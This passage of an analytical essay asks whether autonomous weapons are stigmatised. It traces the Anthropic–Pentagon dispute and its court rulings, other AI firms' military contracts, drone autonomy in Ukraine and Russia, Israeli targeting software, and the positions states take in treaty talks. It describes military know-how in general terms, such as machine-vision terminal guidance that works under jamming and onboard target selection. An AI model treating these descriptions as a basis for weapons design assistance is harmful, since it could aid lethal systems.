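Google's written refusal lasted longest. On 4 February 2025 the company removed its whole list of applications it would not pursue, including the clause on weapons. In the post announcing the new principles, Google argued that there was a global competition for AI leadership, that democracies should lead it, and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that "supports national security". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had signed the pledge in 2018, co-wrote the post. It does not say that Google will build autonomous weapons, and Hassabis may think that he has kept his word, but the company no longer publicly promises not to build them.

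Google's employees objected again in 2024, with less success than in 2018. That spring, the company fired about fifty people after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government. In May, nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking Google to end its military contracts, and Time reported that they had received no meaningful response.

Meanwhile, defence work was becoming prestigious. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four senior technology figures as lieutenant colonels in its reserve, including Meta's chief technology officer and OpenAI's chief product officer. The same month, investors valued Anduril, which openly advertises its autonomous weapons, at $30.5 billion. Few people would publicly associate themselves with work they thought shameful, and neither the executives nor their employers seem to have expected any disgrace.

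### What Anthropic refused

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was an unlikely objector. Its chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had been the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks, where they helped with intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

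The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the most reliable account of what happened next, because it separates undisputed facts from the judge's conclusions. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

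That autumn the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them and kept these two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include similar language. On 24 February he met Amodei and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He threatened to exclude Anthropic as a risk to the supply chain, or use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without the limits, if it did not agree by five o'clock on 27 February. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

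He gave different reasons for the two limits. He wrote that mass domestic surveillance is "incompatible with democratic values". He wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's frontier models are "simply not reliable enough" for them and that the necessary oversight and guardrails don't exist yet. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the department on making the models more reliable. His emails to the department, which the court quotes, made the same case about the weapons, citing the models' failure modes.

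The company refused on principle, and told the court that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", but the principle was against supplying a dangerous product before it works. A chemist who thought nerve gas shameful would not offer to help make it more reliable. Amodei's position resembles that of the survey respondents who rejected an autonomous drone until they read that it made fewer mistakes, and it would also lapse if the weapons became reliable enough.

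### What the government did

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the military six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. In early March the government formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which relies on CNBC's reporting, the government normally reserves that label for firms tied to foreign adversaries.

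Officials condemned Anthropic in moral terms when they could simply have ended the contract. Amodei had offered to help them move to another supplier. Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and called its stance cowardly. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California order, concluded that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic.

Here a government tried to stigmatize the refusal, and for a while it had some effect. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it at least half of its revenue from defence-related clients, and several billion dollars in 2026 alone.

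The courts have so far split. Lin suspended the measures in March and on 27 August ruled most of them unlawful, because they were retaliation for speech and because the first of the two laws concerns sabotage by an adversary. But on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law, two to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority read this law as covering risks from any supplier, hostile or not, and thought the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations.

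According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on two incidents in particular. Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would violate its terms. Lin had read the same record differently, noting that the researchers, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, were using the commercial version and that the company helped fix the problem. She also found it undisputed that Amodei had told the department he had no objection to the operation.

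The two courts also disagreed about what the government was punishing. Lin thought it was the public criticism, which would mean that a company could refuse quietly and lose only the contract. The majority in Washington thought it was the refusal of a contract term. If that ruling stands, any AI company that insists on a limit risks exclusion from the military's whole supply chain, including work it does through other contractors.

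Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a serious argument for the government's side. He grants that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects that a supplier of critical software creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. Most people would not want a software company to decide which lawful operations an elected government may carry out.

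But Anthropic had rather little control in this case. Lin found that the limits existed only in the contract, and that Anthropic could neither see how the military used Claude nor switch it off. The limits would therefore have depended mostly on the department's willingness to keep its promise. However, Fortune (2026) reported that the company also enforced them through safeguards built into its models, which is closer to what worried the judges in Washington.

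### What the rivals agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of the ban. It said it shared Anthropic's concerns and had written them into the contract. The published language allows OpenAI's models to be used for all lawful purposes, except to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This limit therefore depends on the government's own rules, and American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons. OpenAI answered that the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, and that its models would run only in the cloud, so they could not be installed in a weapon. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that the press obtained.

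By July OpenAI was describing the limit more broadly. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes principles under which OpenAI's contracts permit "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems". If the contracts contain that limit without qualification, the Pentagon has accepted from OpenAI much of what it punished Anthropic for requesting. But the February wording may still apply, in which case the contracts restrict less than the principle suggests.

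Other suppliers asked for fewer restrictions. According to press reports, xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified systems by late February. The Information reported in April that Google had signed a similar agreement. Under the reported terms, Google's AI was not intended for use in autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google had no veto over lawful operations.

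Some of these companies' employees took Anthropic's side. More than a hundred Google workers asked for similar limits on the company's Gemini models, Fortune reported, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics at OpenAI, resigned in March. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization deserved more deliberation than they got. But hers is the only prominent resignation of this kind, and OpenAI kept the contract.

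### Where the dispute stands in December 2026

The military has largely replaced Claude. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 10 September that 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had already left Anthropic. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the rest would soon follow. On 20 November the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said on CNBC that the company was still a supply chain risk and that the department did not use Claude for "war activities". He complained of limits on battlefield management and weapons development, a longer list than the two limits in the court record.

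In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the judges to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court acts, one designation is void and the other is in force. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) notes that one government win was enough to put contractors who use Claude at risk.

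Outside the Pentagon, the attempt to make Anthropic disreputable has mostly failed. In spring 2026, while the lawsuits were under way, other parts of the government were already discussing how to use its new Mythos model for cybersecurity. On 3 December, White House officials met the signatories of the administration's AI accord, including Anthropic, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). When the company listed its shares in November, investors valued it at almost $2 trillion, Freedom Bunker reported. A smaller company that depended on defence contracts probably could not have afforded to refuse, as Anthropic evidently could.

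### Why the promises weakened

The simplest reason is that nobody could enforce the refusals. Nobody checked whether signatories kept to the letters and pledges, and a company can rewrite its own principles at any time. Google dropped a seven-year-old commitment in a blog post. A contract clause is firmer because both parties must agree to change it. That may be why the Pentagon fought so hard over two sentences, even though Anthropic had no way to police them.

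The Pentagon could also buy elsewhere. When one capable supplier refuses and others don't, the work goes to a competitor, perhaps after a delay. Suppliers know this, so an executive who would gladly refuse if all the competitors did has little reason to refuse alone. Law can solve this problem, because a ban that covers every supplier puts none of them at a disadvantage. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses.

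However, suppliers are not perfectly interchangeable. Hegseth told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", and CNBC reported that the military kept using it in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. Replacing it took most of a year. If two or three leading developers had refused together, the military would have found it much harder to work around them.

Employees were the main force behind Google's promise in 2018, but many of them have since left or are now outnumbered. Google's parent company had fewer than 90,000 employees in mid-2018 and more than 180,000 at the end of 2024, so at least half of the staff had joined since the protest. Employees also lost leverage, because the companies were competing fiercely for engineers in 2018 but by 2024 had been laying people off for two years, and a threat to resign worried them less. The companies also hired former defense officials,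 such as Caroline Zier, who leads OpenAI's national security initiatives and was previously deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defense.

The patriotic argument probably did more than any of this to make the change respectable. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, engineers could see weapons work as a way to help a democracy, while executives could cite China's progress in AI as a reason to do it. Someone who refuses weapons work because it is shameful has to answer colleagues who say that refusing is shameful. Even Anthropic accepted most of the patriotic argument. Amodei began his refusal by saying that AI should help to defend democracies, and he called the partially autonomous weapons in use in Ukraine "vital".

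Money also mattered, though less directly than critics often suppose. A contract worth up to $200 million is small for Google and not decisive for OpenAI. Companies can gain more from a good relationship with the government, through cloud contracts for example, and lose more from a bad one. Before 2026 they could only guess at the cost of a bad relationship, but now they have Anthropic's estimate of several billion dollars.

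### What is left of them

Some limits have survived. OpenAI says that its contracts still rule out using its AI to direct autonomous weapons, and Anthropic has kept its restriction through nine months of pressure. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use AI in such weapons but was reluctant to defend doing so. Its spokesman said in February that it did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to DW. Michael has since defended the Pentagon's position mainly as a question of who decides, and has said much less in favour of letting a language model choose whom to kill.

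Anduril and its competitors proudly sell autonomous weapons, but no leading developer of general-purpose models advertises that its model selects human targets. Reliability explains part of this, since a model that invents facts is poorly suited to selecting targets. Developers of general-purpose models also sell to schools, hospitals and foreign governments, and need to recruit researchers who may have other offers, so they have more reason than an arms company to care about disapproval.

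Anthropic's refusal is better evidence for the third sign than all the signatures of 2015 and 2018 together, because the company knew what it was likely to lose and refused anyway. But it is one company, and it objected to the technology in its present state. The harder test will come when its engineers conclude that Claude is reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

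## Do armed forces behave as if autonomous weapons were shameful?

The Pentagon fought for months to remove a clause that kept one company's AI out of autonomous weapons, but also said it did not want weapons that operate without human involvement. Other armed forces are buying more autonomy, and most of them likewise promise that a human will stay in control. If armed forces thought autonomous weapons were shameful, we would expect them to hide, deny or excuse using them, and sometimes to go without them even when the weapons would help.

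### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known case is also one of the weakest. In March 2021, the UN experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya reported on the previous year's fighting, in which forces allied with Turkey drove Khalifa Haftar's army away from Tripoli. They wrote that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's retreating convoys. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. According to the experts, its users had programmed it to attack without a data link to an operator.

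Many newspapers reported this as the first time a robot had decided to kill someone. The experts had shown that Kargu-2s were in Libya, in breach of the embargo. But they did not identify anyone a Kargu-2 had killed, or explain how they knew one had attacked on its own. Their sentence also covers piloted drones, which may have done all the damage to the convoys.

That June, the head of STM, which makes the Kargu-2, said the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. STM had been advertising the drone's machine learning, so he was playing down a possible selling point. If his denial was false, it would be a sign of stigma, but it may have been true, and only data from the drones could settle the question.

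### Drones that lose their operator

Most of the autonomy in the war between Russia and Ukraine is a response to jamming. The pilot of a small attack drone steers using video sent over a radio link, which a jammer or a hill can cut in the last few hundred metres. With machine vision, the pilot marks a target on the screen while the link still works, and software on the drone then follows that part of the image and steers into it. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister for the first half of 2026, told Resilience Media that the priority was to lead the drone to its target when "we have no connection". He said his ministry wanted machine vision on all frontline drones, with "automated missions" to come next.

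A drone of this kind is not autonomous under the usual definition, because a human has selected the target. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that this is the only kind of machine vision either side has used at scale. But Blanchard, a researcher at SIPRI, writes in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that autonomous weapons are causing casualties in this war every day. Blanchard is presumably counting more systems as autonomous. Any figure for such casualties is hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

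Both sides have also experimented with letting weapons choose targets without a human. In June 2026 a Ukrainian drone maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, told New Scientist about a test in which ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres towards the front in about ten minutes. They then switched to a "Terminator mode", in which an AI model looked for targets and attacked whatever it found. "There is no connection to the drone at all," he said in the interview, as quoted in Crooks and Liars' *Ukraine Reveals Fully-Autonomous Drones Have Killed Their First Russians* (2026).

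The account is plausible but has little evidence behind it. According to the Ukrainian broadcaster TSN, nobody could film the attack, so the unit sent a piloted drone afterwards and found several dead soldiers and a destroyed truck. Kokhanovskyy was not there and did not name the unit. He said the test took place two years earlier, which would be 2024, during a counteroffensive near Bakhmut, but Ukraine's counteroffensive there was in 2023.

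The evidence for a Russian case is better. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded by a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza reports that it was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. The drones had cameras but no antennas that would have let an operator steer them. Inside, investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a computer module that costs a few hundred dollars. Its memory was not encrypted, so they could examine the terrain images the drone used to navigate and code showing which kinds of object it had been trained to attack. They concluded that an operator had sent the drone to the gas station and that the software had then picked a target there, probably propane tanks. The drone never reached them because it failed to get around a building next to the station, according to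 The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*.

The people who examined the code were all on the Ukrainian side, which has an obvious interest in the conclusion. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the module was its product, but the wreckage that reporters saw came from two other drones. The code is the most important evidence because a drone without an antenna could use stored images only to navigate, and it would look the same from the outside. Russian designers have good reason to build drones that navigate this way where Ukraine jams satellite signals. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* mentions two earlier Russian models with the same module, the V2U and the MS001, so the Zaporizhzhia drone was at least not a one-off.

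Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, called the strike the first documented case in which a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killed civilians. She also pointed out that such technology is not fully autonomous at every stage of an operation, according to Newsbeast's *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας*. The operators chose the gas station, and the software chose what to hit there. It is unclear whether that counts as "selecting" a target under the wording that the experts in Geneva agreed on two months later.

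### What Ukrainians and Russians say about it

Ukrainian officials have spoken about autonomous weapons in different ways. OPB's *Ukraine’s Zelenskyy issues a stark warning about a global arms race* (2025) reported that President Zelensky told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that fully autonomous drones would soon be attacking people with "no human involved", and asked for global rules. TSN reported that the defence ministry did not answer questions about the Terminator test or about whether such weapons are legal in Ukraine. Major Danylo Polozhukho, an officer in a drone battalion, gave the news agency RBC-Ukraine the usual assurance that a human gives the final command to strike.

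Fedorov was openly proud of autonomous weapons. He said in The New York Times' *Enter the killer robots* that they "are the new nuclear weapons" and that countries that had them would be protected. He also said in July that Ukraine was testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. Zelensky dismissed him that month in a wider quarrel over how to run the army, but Fedorov continued to promote them. In September, *Ex-defense minister Fedorov announces new 'Army of Robots' initiative* (Farrell, 2026) reported that he had launched a business venture to replace soldiers with machines and advertised it with an AI-generated video of military robots.

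In his comparison with nuclear weapons, Fedorov seemed to want the rank that a nuclear arsenal brings without accepting that there was any disgrace. According to Prensa Libre's *Exministro de Defensa de Ucrania afirma que los robots con IA*, he told The Washington Post in October that Ukraine could not delay building the weapons to debate the risks, and should get there first and then set the rules. This is partly an excuse, since he appealed to the threat of national extinction, and people don't usually plead necessity for something they consider entirely normal. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* shows the same discomfort in its headline.

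Ukrainians have also used the stigma against Russia. After the Zaporizhzhia strike, which killed three civilians, the colonel who commands the city's air defences said that machines that decide for themselves are a danger to the whole world. This accusation only works on listeners who already think autonomous killing is worse than ordinary killing, although the deaths would have made the strike an outrage anyway.

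Neither Meduza nor The Insider reports a Russian statement about the strike, so their coverage doesn't show whether Russia would deny or defend it. Russian officials show little embarrassment about autonomous weapons in general. Oleg Postnikov, who heads the foreign ministry's arms control department, told the Russian agency Interfax in October 2026 that Russia did not support "radical" states that wanted an immediate ban and saw no convincing reason for new restrictions.

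### Software that proposes targets

Israel's conduct in Gaza looks more like hiding, although its military has also spoken publicly about its targeting software. In November 2023 the army's website proudly described a "target factory" that used The Gospel to produce targets quickly. Earlier that year an officer of Unit 8200, the signals intelligence corps, gave a public talk at Tel Aviv University about software that helped find members of armed groups.

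In April 2024 the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call published interviews with six anonymous intelligence officers. They said the army's other system, Lavender, had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army knew the system was wrong in about a tenth of cases. One officer said he had spent about twenty seconds on each name, mostly to check that the target was a man. The army replied that it had no AI system that identified terrorists or predicted who was one. It said Lavender was only a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

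Nobody seriously disputes that the software exists or that humans formally approved the strikes, but people disagree about how much those humans did, and the army has not released records that would show it. Still, the army's change of tone is some of the best evidence in this record for the fourth sign. It bragged about the software's speed when its audience admired that, and described the software as a mere database when its audience was horrified. But the horror was mostly about the number of dead civilians, and an army accused of killing so many would probably have played down any tool it had used.

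American commanders spoke openly about using AI in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026. The Washington Post reported that the Pentagon's Maven system had Anthropic's Claude built into it and suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by priority. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American forces in the region, confirmed that they were using AI tools and presented the tools' ability to sort through data in seconds as an achievement. He also promised that humans would always make the final decisions about what to shoot.

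It is hard to tell from public sources how carefully anyone examined the proposed targets. On the first day, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed well over a hundred people, according to Iranian officials. American press reports that spring attributed the strike to outdated information about the site. If so, the error may have had nothing to do with AI, but it is the kind of error a person with enough time might catch.

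### The American drone programmes

The United States has been trying to buy autonomous drones in large numbers since August 2023, when Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, announced the Replicator programme. Its goal was to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years to counter China's larger forces. By the deadline it had delivered hundreds, according to press reports, and the Pentagon handed the work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. In 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for more than $50 billion for that group, up from about $225 million the year before.

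A second programme, Drone Dominance, buys small attack drones. NV's *БПЛА наносят оккупантам 95% потерь на фронте*, citing Reuters, puts its scale at just under 200,000 drones ordered by February 2027, for $1.1 billion. Ukraine expects to make six to seven million drones in 2026. NV doesn't describe the American drones as autonomous, and many probably need a pilot, so it would be wrong to count all 200,000 as killer robots.

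American officials have publicised these programmes, and the department would be unlikely to put the word "autonomous" in the name of an office if it thought autonomy disgraceful. Hicks said that a human would always be responsible for the use of force, but a commander can be responsible for an attack without having chosen its target. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but never required a person to approve each strike. That standard may no longer apply after the AI memo of January 2026.

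### North Korea's torpedo

North Korea has given no sign of embarrassment. On 17 October 2026 its state news agency, KCNA, announced a test of the Zam-2.0, a very fast torpedo, and said that "AI technology was applied to the target detection and the guidance function", according to Yeni Şafak's *North Korea tests AI-assisted torpedo system*. It announced another torpedo test on 10 November, with deployment due in early 2027, but gave no specifications, as The Straits Times' *North Korea test-fires new high-speed torpedo weapon system* (2026) noted. The AFP story in Hürriyet Daily News on the opening of the Geneva conference nevertheless said that the country had "boasted" of an AI-enabled torpedo the week before, which seems to conflate the two announcements.

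This boast is weaker evidence than it seems. Homing torpedoes have steered themselves towards the noise of ships since 1943, and even the campaign would ask only for restrictions on a weapon that targets warships. North Korea also boasts of its nuclear missiles, and because it is already an outcast, it has little standing to lose.

### How practice sets the standard

Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss think we miss most of what is happening if we look for the norm only in the Geneva talks. They distinguish fundamental norms, which concern what is morally right, from procedural norms, which concern what works well inside an organisation such as an army. Autonomous functions do well by procedural norms because they make weapons faster, more persistent and less dependent on a radio link. So armed forces adopt them, get used to them, and come to regard the remaining human role as normal, without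 anyone having to win an argument about ethics.

Since about 1980 warships have carried air-defence guns such as the American Phalanx, which can fire at incoming missiles automatically because a sailor would be too slow. The crew switches the gun on, watches it, and stops it if something goes wrong. Few people objected, since the targets were missiles, but the same arrangement was also used for systems that shoot at aircraft. In March 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado for a missile. The crew had less than a minute to decide, and they shot it down, killing two airmen. In a later study with Tom Watts, Bode argued that operators of such systems keep formal control but often lack the time and understanding to question the machine's output.

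Loitering munitions such as the Harpy then extended this minimal human control from self-defence to attack. Governments bought them without any public debate about whether that control was enough. According to the analyst Paul Scharre, at least thirty countries had defensive systems that could fire with a human only supervising by the time diplomats first met to discuss autonomous weapons in 2014. Under a strict standard of human control, many delegates would have had to condemn weapons that their own armies relied on.

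Bode and Huelss (2017) give Britain as an example of how a government can adjust its wording. Britain had declared that it possessed no armed autonomous aircraft and had no intention of developing them. In 2017 its defence ministry defined an autonomous system as one that can understand "higher-level intent" and choose its own course of action. No existing weapon could do that, so the promise ruled out no existing weapon. The ministry also said that British weapons would always be under human control, but it counted a weapon as under human control if a person had helped to set the "appropriate parameters".

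Military practice has weakened norms before. In the Second World War, submarine crews sank merchant ships without warning, which wore down rules that states had agreed on. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* (Bode and Huelss, 2022) argues that something similar happened with armed drones, which made targeted killing convenient and led some states to treat it as acceptable.

The theory fits the Geneva text of September 2026 rather well, since Italy and Turkey both read its duty of control as one that people can meet indirectly. It's harder to show that practice caused this reading. Governments may have held a low standard all along, and nobody asked them about it in 1980. Established use also doesn't always prevent a ban. Armies had laid landmines for decades and thought them indispensable, but most states banned them. And no army has said openly that it lets machines choose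 which people to kill, even after forty years of automatic guns on ships.

### Is the assurance itself a trace of stigma?

That last fact supports a more hopeful reading. Almost everyone involved with autonomous weapons promises that a human decides, though nobody promises that a human aims every shell. They would have little reason to make that promise if autonomous killing carried no stigma. Italy's lies about using gas in Ethiopia similarly showed that it knew others would disapprove. Elke Schwarz and Jessica Dorsey, two academics writing in Asia Times, see the wide agreement on human control as a shared sense that human judgment is central to the laws of war.

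Armed forces may have reasons other than shame to promise human control. The laws of war require commanders to weigh the harm to civilians, so a military lawyer would recommend the same promise even if nobody felt any shame. Soldiers also want control because they don't want their own drones to kill them. And the promise commits them to little, because it can cover anything from an hour's deliberation to a single mouse click.

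We could tell these explanations for restraint apart where they predict different behavior. If the restraint comes from technical limits, it should end soon after the software becomes reliable. If it is public relations, governments will keep the same wording while the human role shrinks, and they will resist anything that lets outsiders check. If it is sincere, armies should maintain it even in secret and even when it loses them battles, and they should punish officers who break the rule.

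Efforts to check the assurance that humans decide have gone badly so far. States removed traceability from the Geneva text, and Israel has not shown how long its officers spent on each name. I would not put much weight on an assurance that governments won't let anyone check, but it still constrains them a little. A government that has said for years that humans decide will find it awkward to announce that they no longer do, and leaked evidence that they don't can embarrass it.

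### Has anyone gone without?

Ukraine is the most interesting place to look for the fifth sign, because it is outnumbered, its enemy jams its drones, and it can build autonomous ones. Defence companies at the press event in June said that the government prohibits AI in the final stage of an attack. According to RBC-Ukraine, full autonomy is kept exceptional because it could hit Ukrainian troops or civilian objects, because it needs elaborate planning, and because of the law. Kokhanovskyy's new company is building ALITA, an air-defence system in which two people will run 64 interceptor drones. An operator will have to give the last command even when the target is another drone.

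The ban could be real restraint, and Ukraine depends on foreign donors whose opinion matters. But Kokhanovskyy said that officials were discussing with the industry whether to loosen the ban, and the tests in Crimea suggest that it already has exceptions. The ban also doesn't yet require a large sacrifice, because the technology is not good enough. A New York Times article carried by the Bulgarian site Dnes.bg reported that in the spring of 2026 AI in Ukrainian weapons was still at an early stage, and that some commanders thought talk of robot warfare was out of touch with conditions in the trenches.

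A few older cases come closer, because the autonomous function existed and somebody chose not to use it:

- **The Super aEgis II.** The South Korean company DoDAAM built this gun turret so that it could fire on its own. One of its engineers told the BBC in 2015 that every customer had asked for safeguards, because they feared the gun might make a mistake, and an operator now has to unlock it.
- **Brimstone.** This British missile can find armoured vehicles with its own radar. The rules for the war in Afghanistan required a person to identify each target, so the Royal Air Force had a version made that follows a laser held on the target. In Libya in 2011 it used the radar mode against a column of military vehicles.
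- **The Tomahawk anti-ship missile.** The US Navy had a version that could search for ships far beyond the horizon. It withdrew the missile in the 1990s, after the Soviet fleet had ceased to be a threat and with doubts remaining about whether it would hit the right ship.

In all three cases, the recorded motive was the risk of hitting the wrong target or the lack of a suitable enemy. None is a clear case of a government giving up a useful autonomous weapon to protect its reputation. Fear of hitting the wrong target does overlap with concern for reputation, since one reason to fear killing the wrong people in Afghanistan was how it would look. But a stigma on the weapon should have applied in Libya too, where the British used the radar once they had a target with few civilians around it.

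## Why did the main military powers refuse binding rules?

The main military powers promise to keep humans in control of autonomous weapons but refuse to put that promise into a treaty. The reasons they give overlap, and a campaign based on shame had a much better chance of overcoming some of these reasons than others.

### The United States

The Pentagon issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012, the same month that Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*. According to a 2024 US submission to the UN Secretary-General, designers must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and again before troops receive them. The exceptions are mainly supervised systems that defend ships and bases against missiles.

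"Appropriate" has no fixed minimum, and for a gun that shoots down missiles it can mean very little human involvement. The Americans also reject the phrase "meaningful human control" because they distinguish control from judgment. They point out that an operator may control every part of a weapon and still exercise hardly any judgment if he reflexively approves whatever the machine recommends. Critics of Israel's targeting software say much the same. But without a minimum, an officer can't use the American standard to determine when a weapon leaves too little to human judgment.

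The directive is also only a department policy, so the department can rewrite it. An update in January 2023 kept most of it, but the Pentagon's AI memo of January 2026 apparently dropped the requirement for human judgment. Stanciuc reports that the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026.

In February 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than fifty states had endorsed by May 2024. It lists ten measures for all military AI, such as testing systems throughout their period of use and being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not binding and does not prohibit any weapons.

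That year the Americans also proposed draft articles in Geneva with Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, Poland and South Korea. The articles follow the two-tier approach that the campaign favours, but they would prohibit only weapons that are already unlawful, such as those designed to target civilians.

The United States opposed a treaty before the current administration took office. In December 2021, under President Biden, an American official in Geneva rejected a binding instrument and suggested a code of conduct, according to SpaceWar's *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots* (2021). The General Assembly resolution that the United States supported in 2023 mostly asked governments for their views, so that vote was consistent with opposing a treaty. The resolution that the United States opposed in October 2026 called for negotiations.

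American diplomats have become more active in their opposition. Military Times' *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026) cites a senior diplomat who says the American position hardened in the six months before September. The United States formally asked at least six countries to support its view of the experts' draft, though one diplomat interpreted this as an effort to reach consensus.

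On 4 November 2026 the United States proposed that the experts spend five more years on a non-binding instrument. According to a Newsweek report carried by the Bulgarian site Vesti.bg, the United States argued that governments can adopt and update non-binding rules faster, and that a treaty would create separate legal regimes because it would bind only the states that ratified it. The argument about speed is hard to reconcile with a five-year timetable. The objection to separate regimes is more serious, although it applies to every treaty that some states refuse to join.

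### Russia

Russia has hardly changed its position in years. In a working paper, the Russian Federation (2021) opposed both a binding instrument and a moratorium. In its 2024 submission to the Secretary-General, it said that faithfully applying existing law could deal with any concerns, and that armies could keep human control through reliable equipment or limits on targets, without controlling the weapon directly. It dismissed "meaningful human control" as a category that only politicizes the discussion.

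Russia still counts a weapon as autonomous only if it works with no operator at all, and its 2024 definition also excludes "ordnance". A loitering munition such as the Harpy is arguably ordnance, so it might not count even though it picks its own target. In the same document, Russia asks states not to divide these weapons into "bad" and "good", which amounts to asking them not to stigmatize any.

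In 2026 Russia fought mostly over procedure. In September it agreed that non-governmental organisations could take part in the preparatory meeting only if they made no accusations against states. Its delegate complained that some countries and civil society groups used humanitarian concerns, "very often invented ones", to justify prohibitions, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026). In November Russia blocked the agenda by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reported that no other state supported the demand.

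Diplomats told the Guardian that the Russians were filibustering while the American delegates looked for a compromise, according to the newsletter Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*. Both governments oppose the treaty, but the United States wants guidelines, while Russia would apparently be content without any.

### China, Israel and India

China can truthfully say that it supports a ban. In April 2018 it came out in favour of prohibiting the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not their development. Its position paper that month listed five features of the weapons it had in mind:

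- They carry enough of a payload to kill.
- No human intervenes at any point in the task.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill regardless of conditions and targets.
- They learn and expand their own abilities beyond what people expect.

Few armies would want a weapon that its owner can't switch off, and the law already forbids indiscriminate ones. A ban on this class would require China to give up almost nothing, and it would not cover the Harpy, which China bought from Israel in the 1990s. China's 2022 proposal to separate "unacceptable" from "acceptable" autonomous weapons defined the unacceptable class about as narrowly as before, although it sounded like the two-tier approach.

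China has kept some distance from the open opponents. In September 2026 its delegate favoured new rules for emerging technologies and a work plan that everyone could accept. China is also not on the lists of resisting states that diplomats gave to journalists in November. It may really disagree with Washington and Moscow, or it may be happy with a stalemate and see no need to take the blame for one while Russia is already blocking the talks.

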